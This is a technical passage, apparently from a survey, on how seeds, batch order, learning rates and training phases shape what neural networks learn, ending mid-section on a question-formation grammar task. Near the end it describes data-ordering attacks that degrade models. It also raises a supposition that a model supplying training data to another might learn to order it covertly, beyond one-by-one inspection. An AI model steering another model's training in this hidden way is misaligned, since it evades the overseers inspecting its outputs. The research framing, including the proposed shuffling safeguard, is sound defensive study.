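$$T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac1b\sum_{k<K}\eta_k^2$$

An epoch on $N$ examples has $N/b$ steps, so for a fixed number of epochs $T_{\text{SGD}}$ is proportional to $\eta^2/b^2$. Going from 300 to 5,000 epochs multiplies it by about 17, but a learning rate ten times higher multiplies it by 100. The measured spreads follow it quite closely:

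| Batch size | Initial learning rate | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ relative to the first row | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The corresponding measure for Adam is $\sum_k\eta_k$. It contains the learning rate instead of its square, so it grows much faster when the learning rate is small. For a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the measure is $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$. Adding such a penalty to SGD, with $\lambda=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.01, cut the spread to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

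However, the learning rate does more than scale the noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) reviews a result in which SGD learns a weak feature shared by many examples when the learning rate is large, but barely learns it when the rate is small. It also describes a case in which large steps help during a single pass in a fixed order, where the updates involve no randomness. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate is therefore a cleaner test of noise than comparing learning rates.

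Das and colleagues found the large spread with a training recipe that they chose for diagnosis and that few people would use. With a well-tuned recipe for SGD (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered pictures), the networks reached 94.2% with a spread of 0.0 points. Their figures also do not measure variation between seeds, because they deliberately varied the initial scale, whereas a new seed normally draws different weights at the same scale. SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 differed more from SGD at 0.1 with weight decay than it did from Adam, so a reported difference between "SGD" and "Adam" may be partly due to the settings chosen for each.

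## How the order of examples affects the weights

Order matters because each step changes the weights, so a minibatch's gradient depends on which minibatches came before it. The size of this effect is easiest to calculate for two batches.

### Swapping two batches

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on batches A and B at the current weights $\theta$. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices of second derivatives, or Hessians, which give the rate at which each gradient changes as the weights move. A plain gradient step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. B's gradient at the new position is then approximately $g_B-\eta H_B g_A$, so a step on A followed by a step on B ends at

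$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A$$

The opposite order gives the same expression with A and B exchanged. The terms in $\eta$ are identical, so they drop out of the difference:

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}=\eta^2\,(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)+O(\eta^3)$$

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for losses whose second derivatives change smoothly.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and two training examples, A and B. A has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1, and B has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at +1. Both second derivatives are 1. Training starts at 0, where the average of the two losses is lowest, with a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$.

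| Order | Weight after the first step | Gradient at the second step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.01 |
| B, then A | +0.1 | +1.1 | −0.01 |

The final weights differ by 0.02, which matches the formula's value of $0.1^2\times(1\times1-1\times(-1))=0.02$. Each order ends nearer the optimum of its last batch because the first step moves the weight away from that optimum, which makes the last gradient slightly larger. Halving the learning rate would cut the difference to a quarter.

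### What cancels over an epoch

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to an epoch of $M$ minibatches:

$$\theta_M=\theta_0-\eta M\,\nabla L(\theta_0)+\eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k<j}H_jg_k+O(M^3\eta^3)$$

The term in $\eta$ is the same for every order, because each example appears exactly once. The order affects only the double sum, where each pair of batches contributes $H_jg_k$ if batch $k$ came first and $H_kg_j$ if batch $j$ came first.

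Reshuffling a dataset therefore introduces much less randomness than drawing each minibatch independently. In the example, two independent draws have a 1/4 chance of picking A both times, which leaves the weight at −0.19, and the same chance of picking B both times, which leaves it at +0.19. Reshuffling uses each batch once, so the weight ends within 0.01 of zero.

Over many epochs, the effect of order depends on whether the small shifts point the same way. If training repeats A then B, each epoch multiplies the weight by 0.81 and adds 0.01, so the weight settles at about 0.053. With B then A, it settles at about −0.053. If the examples are reshuffled before every epoch, the sign of the 0.01 is random, and the weight fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.017.

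The loss in this example pulls the weight back, which limits how far the shifts can add up. A neural network also has many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so this pull is weak. With no pull at all, 100 shifts of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically only to about 0.1 if their signs are random. A consistent order therefore produces drift proportional to the number of epochs $N$, while independent shuffles produce a spread proportional to $\sqrt N$. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, derives the same two growth rates for a run divided into short windows. The derivation assumes that each window's effect on later ones fades, and it holds only while the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the local approximation to work.

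### What remains after averaging

The effects of random batch order do not cancel completely, even on average. Every sequence of batches has a reverse, so across all sequences each pair of batches contributes the average of $H_jg_k$ and $H_kg_j$, which is usually not zero.

If we replace A's loss with $\tfrac32(\theta+\tfrac13)^2$, its gradient at 0 is still 1, so the two gradients still cancel there and full-batch descent would not move $\theta$. But the curvature of A's loss is now 3. Training on A then B still ends at +0.01, while B then A ends at −0.03, giving an average of −0.01. On average, training moves towards −0.2, where the sum of the two batches' squared gradients is smallest.

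This is where the penalty on minibatch gradients that Geiping and colleagues added to full-batch training comes from. Smith and colleagues derived it by holding the contents of the minibatches fixed and averaging over their order. In the example, one epoch of descent on the penalty accounts for the whole shift of −0.01, so random shuffling has a systematic effect as well as a random one. The penalty might work slightly against a shortcut, since the examples that contradict a shortcut keep producing large gradients. Smith and colleagues tested whether the penalty improves test accuracy, but did not look at which features it favours.

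They also describe a sequence that removes the random part to second order. The second epoch runs through the same minibatches in reverse, so each pair appears once in each order. In the first example, A, B, B, A ends at −0.0019, while A, B, A, B ends at +0.0181. Arranging the data this way makes the order matter less, at least when the learning rate is small.

The learning rates people use are often too large for this theory. The theory omits terms of order $M^3\eta^3$, so $M\eta$ has to be small. With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, $M\eta$ is about 39. Smith and colleagues call their approximation extreme and accept that the higher-order terms may matter in practice.

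*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) relaxes part of this restriction by allowing the loss to be sharply curved relative to the step size, though the weights must still move only a little. Along sharply curved directions, reshuffled SGD behaves on average like SGD with independently drawn minibatches. Along flat directions, it steadily reduces the variation between the gradients of individual examples, and it crosses flat regions faster and with smaller oscillations. Beneventano does not claim that the two kinds of sampling must end in different minima, so we learn more from the theory about the path SGD takes than about which features the finished network uses.

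### Optimisers that carry gradients forward

The calculations so far assume plain gradient steps. Momentum changes the result because it applies part of each gradient only in later steps. Suppose the optimiser keeps a running average $m\leftarrow0.9m+0.1g$, starting from zero, and moves the weight by $-\eta m$. In the first example, training on A then B now leaves the weight at −0.0089, nearer the optimum of the first batch, because A's gradient has acted in both steps and most of B's has yet to be applied.

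After 16 steps with roughly constant gradients, the optimizer has applied about 81% of the first gradient's total effect and 10% of the last one's. The order now affects the weights in proportion to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. Part of this difference is only timing, since later steps will apply the rest of the last gradient. But by then, updates from other batches will also have moved the weights.

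Sweeney checked the scaling on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, by replaying the same blocks of data in different orders and at several learning rates, each time from the same saved weights and optimiser state. The variance of the results across orders grew as $\eta^{1.83}$ with AdamW, $\eta^{2.00}$ with momentum and $\eta^{4.00}$ with plain SGD. Variance scales as the square of the effect, so the exponents for momentum and SGD match the theory and the one for AdamW is close. The effect can be large enough to reverse a close comparison between runs that differ in their shuffling.

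A practitioner can also remove the part of the effect that comes from the optimiser's stored state. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, compared training interventions in the order A then B with the reverse, using five image architectures and two datasets. The stored state amplified the first intervention's influence on the second, and clearing it between the two interventions neutralised the effect. This is why the survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists data order and optimiser state as separate sources of memory. An "effect of order" reported with AdamW may largely be an interaction between data order and optimiser state.

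### Predicting the better order

Nothing in the order term is random once the two batches are known, so a practitioner can calculate it and choose an order accordingly. Suppose the aim is a low loss on some target data E, whose gradient is $g_E$. The difference between the two orders is approximately

$$L_E(\theta_{AB})-L_E(\theta_{BA})\approx\eta^2\,g_E\cdot(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$$

If the formula gives a negative value, A should come first. In the first example, when the target is batch B, its gradient at the start is −1 and the bracket is 2. The formula gives −0.02, so B should come last, which is correct.

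In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney applied a slightly refined version of this rule to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Each of the 1,020 trials used two sources of text for training, such as legal documents and computer code, and a third for measuring the loss. Sweeney calculated the prediction once, before training, and then trained the model in both orders for various numbers of plain SGD steps.

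| Steps on each source | Correct predictions of the better order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy falls in longer runs because the weights move too far from their starting point for the initial gradients and Hessians to still apply. With AdamW, the same rule was right only 57.1% of the time at 20 steps, as one would expect if AdamW's running averages dominate the effect of order.

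The calculation also extends to many sources. Sweeney used it to choose the order in which a model should train on 85 programming languages to lower its loss on Python code. With one training step per language, this order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders.

These experiments show that a practitioner can predict the effect of a given order over short stretches of training. Because they trained only a small part of the network and measured loss, they are not evidence that order changed the features.

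### An order that selected a feature

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) provides evidence on how order affects features. It trained a network to add numbers modulo 9973, which is like adding hours on a clock with 9,973 positions. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. The training set contained 300,000 of the about 99.5 million possible pairs of numbers, or 0.3%.

LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW on the same pairs in four different orders. All four runs started from the same weights and used every pair once per epoch. Guessing would score 0.01%.

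| Order of the pairs | Same order every epoch? | Test accuracy | Share of gradient attributed to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted so that the first number rises in steps of 99 | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 487 | 83% |
| One random shuffle | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 659 | 84% |
| A new random shuffle each time | No | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | 87% |
| Sorted by the answer | Yes | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | 89% |

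The network with fresh shuffles memorised its training pairs completely and learned almost nothing about the other pairs. Sorting the training pairs by answer prevented even memorisation. Each minibatch contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers and the next contained different ones, so successive steps worked against each other.

The internal solutions differed too. Networks can solve this task by placing each number on a circle. At frequency $F$, the number $n$ sits $nF/9973$ turns around the circle, so adding two numbers adds their turns, and whole turns drop out as they do on a clock. Any whole-number frequency that is not a multiple of 9973 gives every number its own position. The network combines several frequencies because any single one places some numbers too close together to tell apart. Thousands of frequencies are therefore valid features for this task, and the data does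 not determine which ones a network learns.

In the order with steps of 99, the network based its solution on frequency 101, which was the strongest in its input layer by the third epoch. Its multiples 202, 404 and 808 followed. Frequency 101 comes from the step size, since $9973/99\approx100.7$. At this frequency, a step of 99 goes around the circle $99\times101/9973\approx1.003$ times, so consecutive values of the first number land in almost the same place. Under the repeated random shuffle, the strongest frequency at first was 2205, which is unrelated to steps of 99.

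LeDoux repeated the experiment with steps of 99 on six seeds, each with different initial weights and a different sample of 300,000 pairs. Frequency 101 was the strongest on all six. Five of the networks generalised within 700 epochs, and the sixth stalled at 20–25% accuracy. The order therefore determined the strongest frequency more reliably than it determined whether the network generalised. With the repeated random shuffle, the network generalised on all six seeds.

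### How far the result reaches

LeDoux attributes the effect to the term $H_Bg_A$, which adds up when the same sequence repeats and cancels when it does not. The experiment fits that explanation but cannot confirm it, because repeating an order also keeps the same examples together in every minibatch. In the order with steps of 99, a minibatch of 256 pairs held only eight or nine different values of the first number, spaced 99 apart. Each minibatch therefore already contained the pattern, without any interaction between minibatches. LeDoux does not separate the grouping from the sequence and leaves that to later work. Keeping the minibatches fixed and shuffling only their sequence would show which of the two is needed.

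The contrast between 99.5% and 0.30% is also based on fewer repeat runs than the frequency result. LeDoux ran the fresh shuffle and the sort by answer on one seed each, reasoning that earlier research made their outcomes unsurprising. Networks trained on this kind of task often generalise long after they have memorised the data, so the shuffled network might have succeeded with more training.

The order of examples determined whether a network generalised only when training data was very scarce. When data was plentiful, a fixed order helped much less. LeDoux also trained networks on addition modulo 97 with 26.5% of all pairs, using five seeds for each order. All the networks generalised, and the fixed orders reduced the number of epochs needed by about 9% to 32%, depending on the order and the strength of the weight decay.

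Modular addition is also unusually favourable to this effect. Almost any repeated sequence of numbers has some periodic pattern, and in this task every periodic pattern is a usable feature. With photographs of birds, a pattern in the order need not correspond to a usable feature. LeDoux responds to this kind of worry by citing GraB, a method that uses examples' past gradients to choose their order and speeds up training on images and text. GraB shows that some orders train networks faster than random ones on ordinary data, but nobody has shown that it changes which features a network uses.

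LeDoux's headline figure, that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient, calls for even more caution. LeDoux paused training at the start of an epoch, ran three freshly shuffled epochs from the same weights, and averaged their gradients. LeDoux then attributed the part of the actual epoch's gradient that pointed along this average to content, and the rest to order. The share attributed to order was almost the same in all four runs, and highest in the one that learned nothing. A large difference in gradient between shuffles may have no lasting effect on the weights, because the next epoch can undo it.

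The reported measurements are also inconsistent with the formula, which makes the two parts perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them should be zero, but LeDoux reports average cosines between 0.25 and 0.41. At least one of these quantities must have been calculated differently from the published definition.

The only published response so far seems to be a remark in Sweeney's paper on optimiser memory. Sweeney considers the two sets of results compatible, but notes that a large share of the gradient at each step need not make a large difference to where training ends. The result comes from one author's experiment on one artificial task, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no independent replication. LeDoux has released the code and data, and estimates that the main results take less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor.

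### Orders chosen to do harm

Researchers knew before LeDoux's experiment that a deliberately chosen order could change what a network learns. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether someone who controlled only the order of the data could damage a model. The researchers tried four harmful orders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and AGNews (news articles labelled by topic).

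| Dataset | Test accuracy, ordinary order | Test accuracy, harmful orders of the batches | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | −10.9 to −12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | −21.5 to −24.1 |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | −0.5 to +0.9 |

The image networks still fitted more than 99% of their training examples, so the damage did not show up in their training accuracy. The news classifier was almost unaffected, but it was also a much simpler model, so the difference could be due to the model, the data, or both.

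Changing which examples shared a batch did far more harm than changing the order of intact batches. Regrouping examples left even the best networks with 26–31% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is another reason to separate grouping from sequence in LeDoux's experiment, which fixed both.

Lower test accuracy means the networks learned something different, but it doesn't show which features they learned. LeDoux raises a related concern about systems in which one model supplies training data to another. If the first model's reward depends on how well the second performs, the first model could learn to supply data in particular orders without anyone intending it, and inspecting the examples one by one would not reveal this. No one has demonstrated this in practice. As a safeguard, LeDoux proposes having an independent process shuffle the data.

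Order usually matters little because a fresh shuffle gives its effects no consistent direction, which is also why shuffling works as a safeguard. A structured order can give them a consistent direction, and in LeDoux's task it determined the network's main feature on every seed. Order is therefore a source of chance that practitioners might also be able to control, but they would need to know which order favours the feature they want. LeDoux could work that out from the mathematics of modular addition, while Sweeney's rule needs a loss that already measures the desired behaviour. For a shortcut in photographs or X-rays, such a loss requires examples on which the shortcut and the core feature disagree.

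## Training on one thing before another

Shuffling cancels most of the second-order effect of batch order, but order can have a larger effect when training is split into distinct phases. Thousands of consecutive steps on the same kind of data or the same objective can move the weights a long way before the next phase begins. Practitioners usually choose the phases deliberately, so they already control this kind of order.

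### Learning the hard feature first

Networks usually learn easy features before hard ones, so an easy feature might dominate because it is easy or because the network learned it first. Lampinen and colleagues separated the two explanations by making a network learn the hard feature first.

Each input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, $A$, which the researchers copied into four places. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1:

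$$\text{easy}=A,\qquad \text{hard}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

The remaining entries were noise. The network had a separate output for each of the two features and had to get both right, whereas a shortcut and a core feature compete for one label. Every step used all 4,096 training examples, so only the order of the tasks could matter.

To measure how strongly the network represented a feature, the researchers took the activity $\phi(x)$ of its last hidden layer and found the linear map $W_f$ that best predicts this activity from the feature's value $f(x)$ alone. The feature's strength is the share of the activity that the prediction accounts for:

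$$R_f^2=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\lVert W_f f(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\right]$$

A network can compute a feature well even if the feature's $R^2$ is low. Suppose a layer has two units, one at +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature and the other at +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The squared length of the activity is always 10, of which the easy feature accounts for 9, so its $R^2$ is 0.9 and that of the hard feature is 0.1. But the sign of each unit gives the value of its feature perfectly.

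Networks trained on both tasks at once reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both, but the easy feature took up far more of their activity. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned the easy task, especially while they were learning the hard one. Other networks learned the hard task first and then trained on both. The hard feature began with the larger share, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than after joint training, but the easy feature still dominated. These results are averages over ten networks.

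Part of the remaining gap arises because $R^2$ for the finished feature excludes activity that represents intermediate steps. A network can build the odd-or-even rule from many different intermediate combinations of the four entries. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activity all 16 patterns of the four entries explained together. By this measure, the easy feature was still well ahead after joint training. After hard-first training the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead. Explaining the whole gap required both the order of learning and the many ways of building the hard feature.

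The order of the tasks changed the networks' representations but had little effect on their answers, so on this test the networks were path dependent in representation but not in behaviour.

How strongly a network represents each feature can still matter later. When both features predicted a label well, new classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity relied mostly on the easy one. Strengthening the hard feature earlier might weaken that preference but may not reverse it, since the easy feature was still more strongly represented even after training on the hard feature first.

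Being learned first gives a feature an advantage in these experiments but does not determine the outcome. In transformers that learned one feature after another, order had a weaker effect just before the output. But the ranking of features in the encoder, the part that reads the input, changed little once the network had learned the first few. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects learned colour before shape but represented shape more strongly.

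### What an early phase leaves behind

Temporarily changing the objective can also alter a network's answers. In the demonstration from the 2022 discussion of path dependence, a brief L1 penalty changed the boundary between the classes, and the change was still there 5,000 steps later. The gradients were exact, so gradient noise played no part. A likely reason the change lasted is that neurons that the penalty pushed close to zero receive very little gradient and recover slowly, if at all. This is a single toy example, and 5,000 steps do not prove the change is permanent.

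Research on larger networks began with an analogy to animals. A kitten that cannot see through one eye early in life may never see well through it, but the same deprivation does little harm to an adult cat. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar critical period in image networks. They first trained on CIFAR-10 photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again, then on the sharp photographs for another 160 epochs.

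If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never caught up, and their error rate rose as much as threefold. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they began around epoch 30, and hardly any when they began late. Turning the photographs upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Networks trained on blurred photographs learn features that ignore fine detail and keep using them after the blur is removed, whereas noise contains nothing to learn.

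Later work connected this effect to which features a network uses. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) gave a network two inputs, like two eyes. After normal training, the units used both equally. Blurring early in training did permanent damage, even though both inputs were sharp by the end and each carried some information the other lacked. The damage was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without activation functions, and linked feature learning to competition between sources of information.

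The damage was less permanent than it first seemed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. After 140 blurred epochs the rate was about 0.0014, so training on sharp photographs began with very small steps. Resetting the rate to 0.1 at that point almost closed the gap. Achille and colleagues had also seen a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the decay cannot be the only cause. But how much of the damage lasts depends heavily on the learning rate.

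Pawlak also degraded the photographs of only some classes. In that first phase, image quality was a shortcut because it narrowed down the class. The networks later often confused the degraded classes with the others, but rarely confused the classes that had always been clean with one another. Resetting the learning rate helped less here, and overall accuracy could stay high enough to hide the problem.

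An early phase of training can reduce a network's final accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the data used in that phase. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images until it converged, then on the full training set. With the Adam optimizer, it reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the full set from the start. With SGD, the accuracies were 51.7% and 56.2%. Both kinds of network fitted their training data equally well. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss is convex, by less than one percentage point.

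Even a few epochs of training on the first half did damage. In the second phase, the new photographs produced much larger gradients than the familiar ones. Ash and Adams's remedy was to multiply every weight by a number below 1 and add a little random noise before the second phase. This evened out the gradients and kept most of what the network had learned.

They ran the main comparison at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, the settings at which Das and colleagues found that SGD preserves the scale of the initial weights. Larger learning rates could close the gap, but then the final weights had little relation to those from the first phase, and training took as long as it would have from scratch. When Pawlak trained on just 1,000 photographs first and then reset the learning rate to 0.1, the gap disappeared. How much an earlier phase affects the final network therefore seems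 to depend on how far later training can move the weights.

### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning presents easy examples before hard ones. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image networks to find out when this helps. They ranked each photograph by how consistently networks trained without it classified it correctly. They started training on a small share of the photographs and added the rest according to one of 180 schedules. They tested each schedule with the easiest photographs first, with the hardest first, and in random order.

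On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with clean labels and 35,200 training steps, none of the versions beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. The random order did as well as the sorted ones, which suggests that any small benefit came from the growing size of the training set. Easy-first training helped when some labels were wrong, or when training lasted 1,760 steps or fewer.

Wu and colleagues also recorded when each photograph was learned, meaning the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Under ordinary training, similar architectures learned the photographs in much the same order. Putting the hardest photographs first made networks learn them sooner but, again, did not make the networks more accurate in the end. However, accuracy on ordinary test photographs would not reveal a change in features.

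LeDoux gives another reason not to read this as proof that order is unimportant. Wu and colleagues reshuffled the examples within each stage, so the second-order effects could not add up. Their null result applies to easy-to-hard stages, not to a fixed sequence that repeats every epoch.

Language models mostly see each text once, which resembles the short training runs in which curricula helped. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) reports that easy-first orders matched the performance of ordinary training in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Using a curriculum only as a warm-up, followed by random order, gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%. To test whether the gains came only from leaving out difficult texts, *Beyond Random Sampling* took three curricula whose performance had peaked before the end of training and shuffled the texts used up to the peak. Models trained on the shuffled texts beat the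 ordinary baseline but did worse than models that read the same texts in order.

The advantage seems to shrink in larger models. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with the same passages in random order or in one of three orders sorted by vocabulary, such as from rare words to common ones. In a statistical model fitted to the training histories, every order went through the same sequence of phases, and sorting mainly changed how long each phase lasted. Random order produced noisier gradients in the smallest models, but the differences had narrowed by 410 million weights. Reversing one of the sorted orders removed much of its accuracy advantage. Sorting also changed when material from each source appeared, with more computer code early in one of the orders,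 so the benefit may not come from difficulty.

### Saving the best data for last

Developers of large language models now commonly train in stages, regardless of the evidence on curricula. A long stage on general web text comes first, and a shorter stage, often called mid-training, adds carefully chosen text such as mathematics and code. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, point out that the learning rate usually falls during training, so the best data arrives when the model can learn least from it.

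*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this conflict in more than 250 runs. One series started with a model of 630 million weights, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on 21 billion more tokens, 10% of them mathematics. The amount of mathematics was fixed, so mixing it with web text meant introducing it earlier. If mathematics makes up a share $\gamma$ of the last stage and $\alpha$ of the whole run, the last stage must begin after a fraction $1-\alpha/\gamma$ of the run. The table gives values for $\alpha=10\%$ and a learning rate that falls steadily to zero.

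| Mathematics in the last stage | Last stage begins after | Average learning rate in that stage, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% of the run | 5% |
| 50% | 80% of the run | 10% |
| 20% | 50% of the run | 25% |

When the learning rate fell during training, a last stage that mixed mathematics with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than a last stage of mathematics alone. When the learning rate was constant, it was best to save all the mathematics for the end. Under a falling rate, starting the mathematics earlier lets the model learn it with larger steps, but also leaves more web text to be learned afterwards, which can weaken the effect of the mathematics. The best schedules kept the learning rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied this timing, the best decay took up between 10% and 40%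 of the period with mathematics.

Other recent results fit this account. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the learning rate had been falling throughout. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a mixture with 80% specialised data did substantially worse than one with 10% when introduced late in training, but better when introduced earlier.

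The best point in training to use high-quality data can also be predicted. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on the batches they had seen at each point in training. High-quality data helped most where this loss was lowest, which under some schedules was well before the end. With AdamW, the shape of this loss curve depended on a single timescale set by the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so the best point can be estimated from these settings before training starts.

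These studies measured loss and benchmark scores, which do not show whether a model relies on a shortcut. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closer, because it measured how models responded to attempts to draw out harmful text. The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model was later used to generate text. With ordinary generation, models were most robust if the data first appeared after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With a method that steers towards safer continuations, including the data from the start worked best.

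### A phase before pretraining

The clearest evidence that an early phase can have lasting effects comes from training on artificial sequences before any language. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used sequences of instructions that each put a symbol on top of a stack or take the top one off. The model must then list the symbols that are left. These sequences made up about 1% of the training data.

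Small language models that began with this phase later did better on questions that need several steps of reasoning. On one set of questions, the score rose by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the one before. The models were no better at predicting ordinary text, so the usual measure of progress in pretraining would not have shown the difference.

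The researchers then moved the same phase to different points in the training of a model with 135 million weights. It helped most at the start and less at a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through language training. After language training, it gave no average gain. Models that had started with the stack task kept their advantage at every checkpoint tested, through billions of tokens of text.

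The benefit also depended on what the extra phase taught. Models trained first on a queue, where the oldest symbol leaves first instead of the newest, did worse on the questions than models with no extra phase. The arrangement of the learned weights mattered too, not only their sizes. Shuffling the weights within each layer's matrices kept their sizes but removed most of the advantage on an artificial reasoning task.

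These models were small, and a head start might fade in larger ones or with more text. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. The main artificial task was a language of interleaved brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The models trained on this language for 500 steps, then on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had thought the brackets prepare a model for the nested structure of grammar.

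The first column of results below covers three model sizes and four text mixtures, with 21 billion tokens each. A gain in this column counts as stable if its average exceeded its standard deviation across checkpoints. The second column covers longer runs, of up to 100 billion tokens for models with 3 billion weights and 75.5 billion tokens for models with 7 billion weights.

| Ability tested | Stable gain, combinations of size and text | Any gain, checkpoints of the longer runs |
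|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 10 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Repeating a list from earlier in the text | 7 of 12 | 10 of 14 |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 1 of 12 | 4 of 14 |

Of the general and grammatical benefits, only the general one persisted. At 3 billion weights, a model first trained on brackets scored 62.3 on the benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of one mixture, while a model without that phase scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion weights, the average gain fell to 0.6 points but stayed positive throughout. Spending the first 500 steps on ordinary text instead of brackets produced almost no gain, so the benefit did not come from the extra steps. The benefit did depend on the later training data. Removing web text from one mixture, leaving only code and mathematics, reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2.

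Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the brackets to find a particular item far back in a sequence. Two other tasks that require this also helped. A task that only requires removing repeated symbols, which a model can do by remembering which ones have appeared, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points at 3 billion weights. This explanation is still tentative because it rests on four artificial tasks, with a single run for most settings.

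Training on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text did not undo the harm from 500 steps on the wrong task. A practitioner can evidently change how a model turns out by choosing what it learns first. But researchers expected the bracket task to teach grammar, and only larger experiments showed that its benefit probably came from something else.

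## When runs differ only in their random seed

In most of the experiments so far, networks trained in the same way ended up relying on the same feature. The strongest evidence that chance can also determine which feature a network relies on comes from an English grammar task. Networks trained on the same data with the same settings scored perfectly on ordinary test examples but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

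### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results when another clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and the main verb.

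| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

English follows the hierarchical rule, so the structure of the sentence is the core feature and the order of the words is the shortcut.

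Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on questions where the hierarchical and linear rules give the same answer, then tested them on questions where the answers differ. A network scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. For each version of the training data, they trained 50 networks with different seeds. Every network answered all the ordinary test questions correctly.

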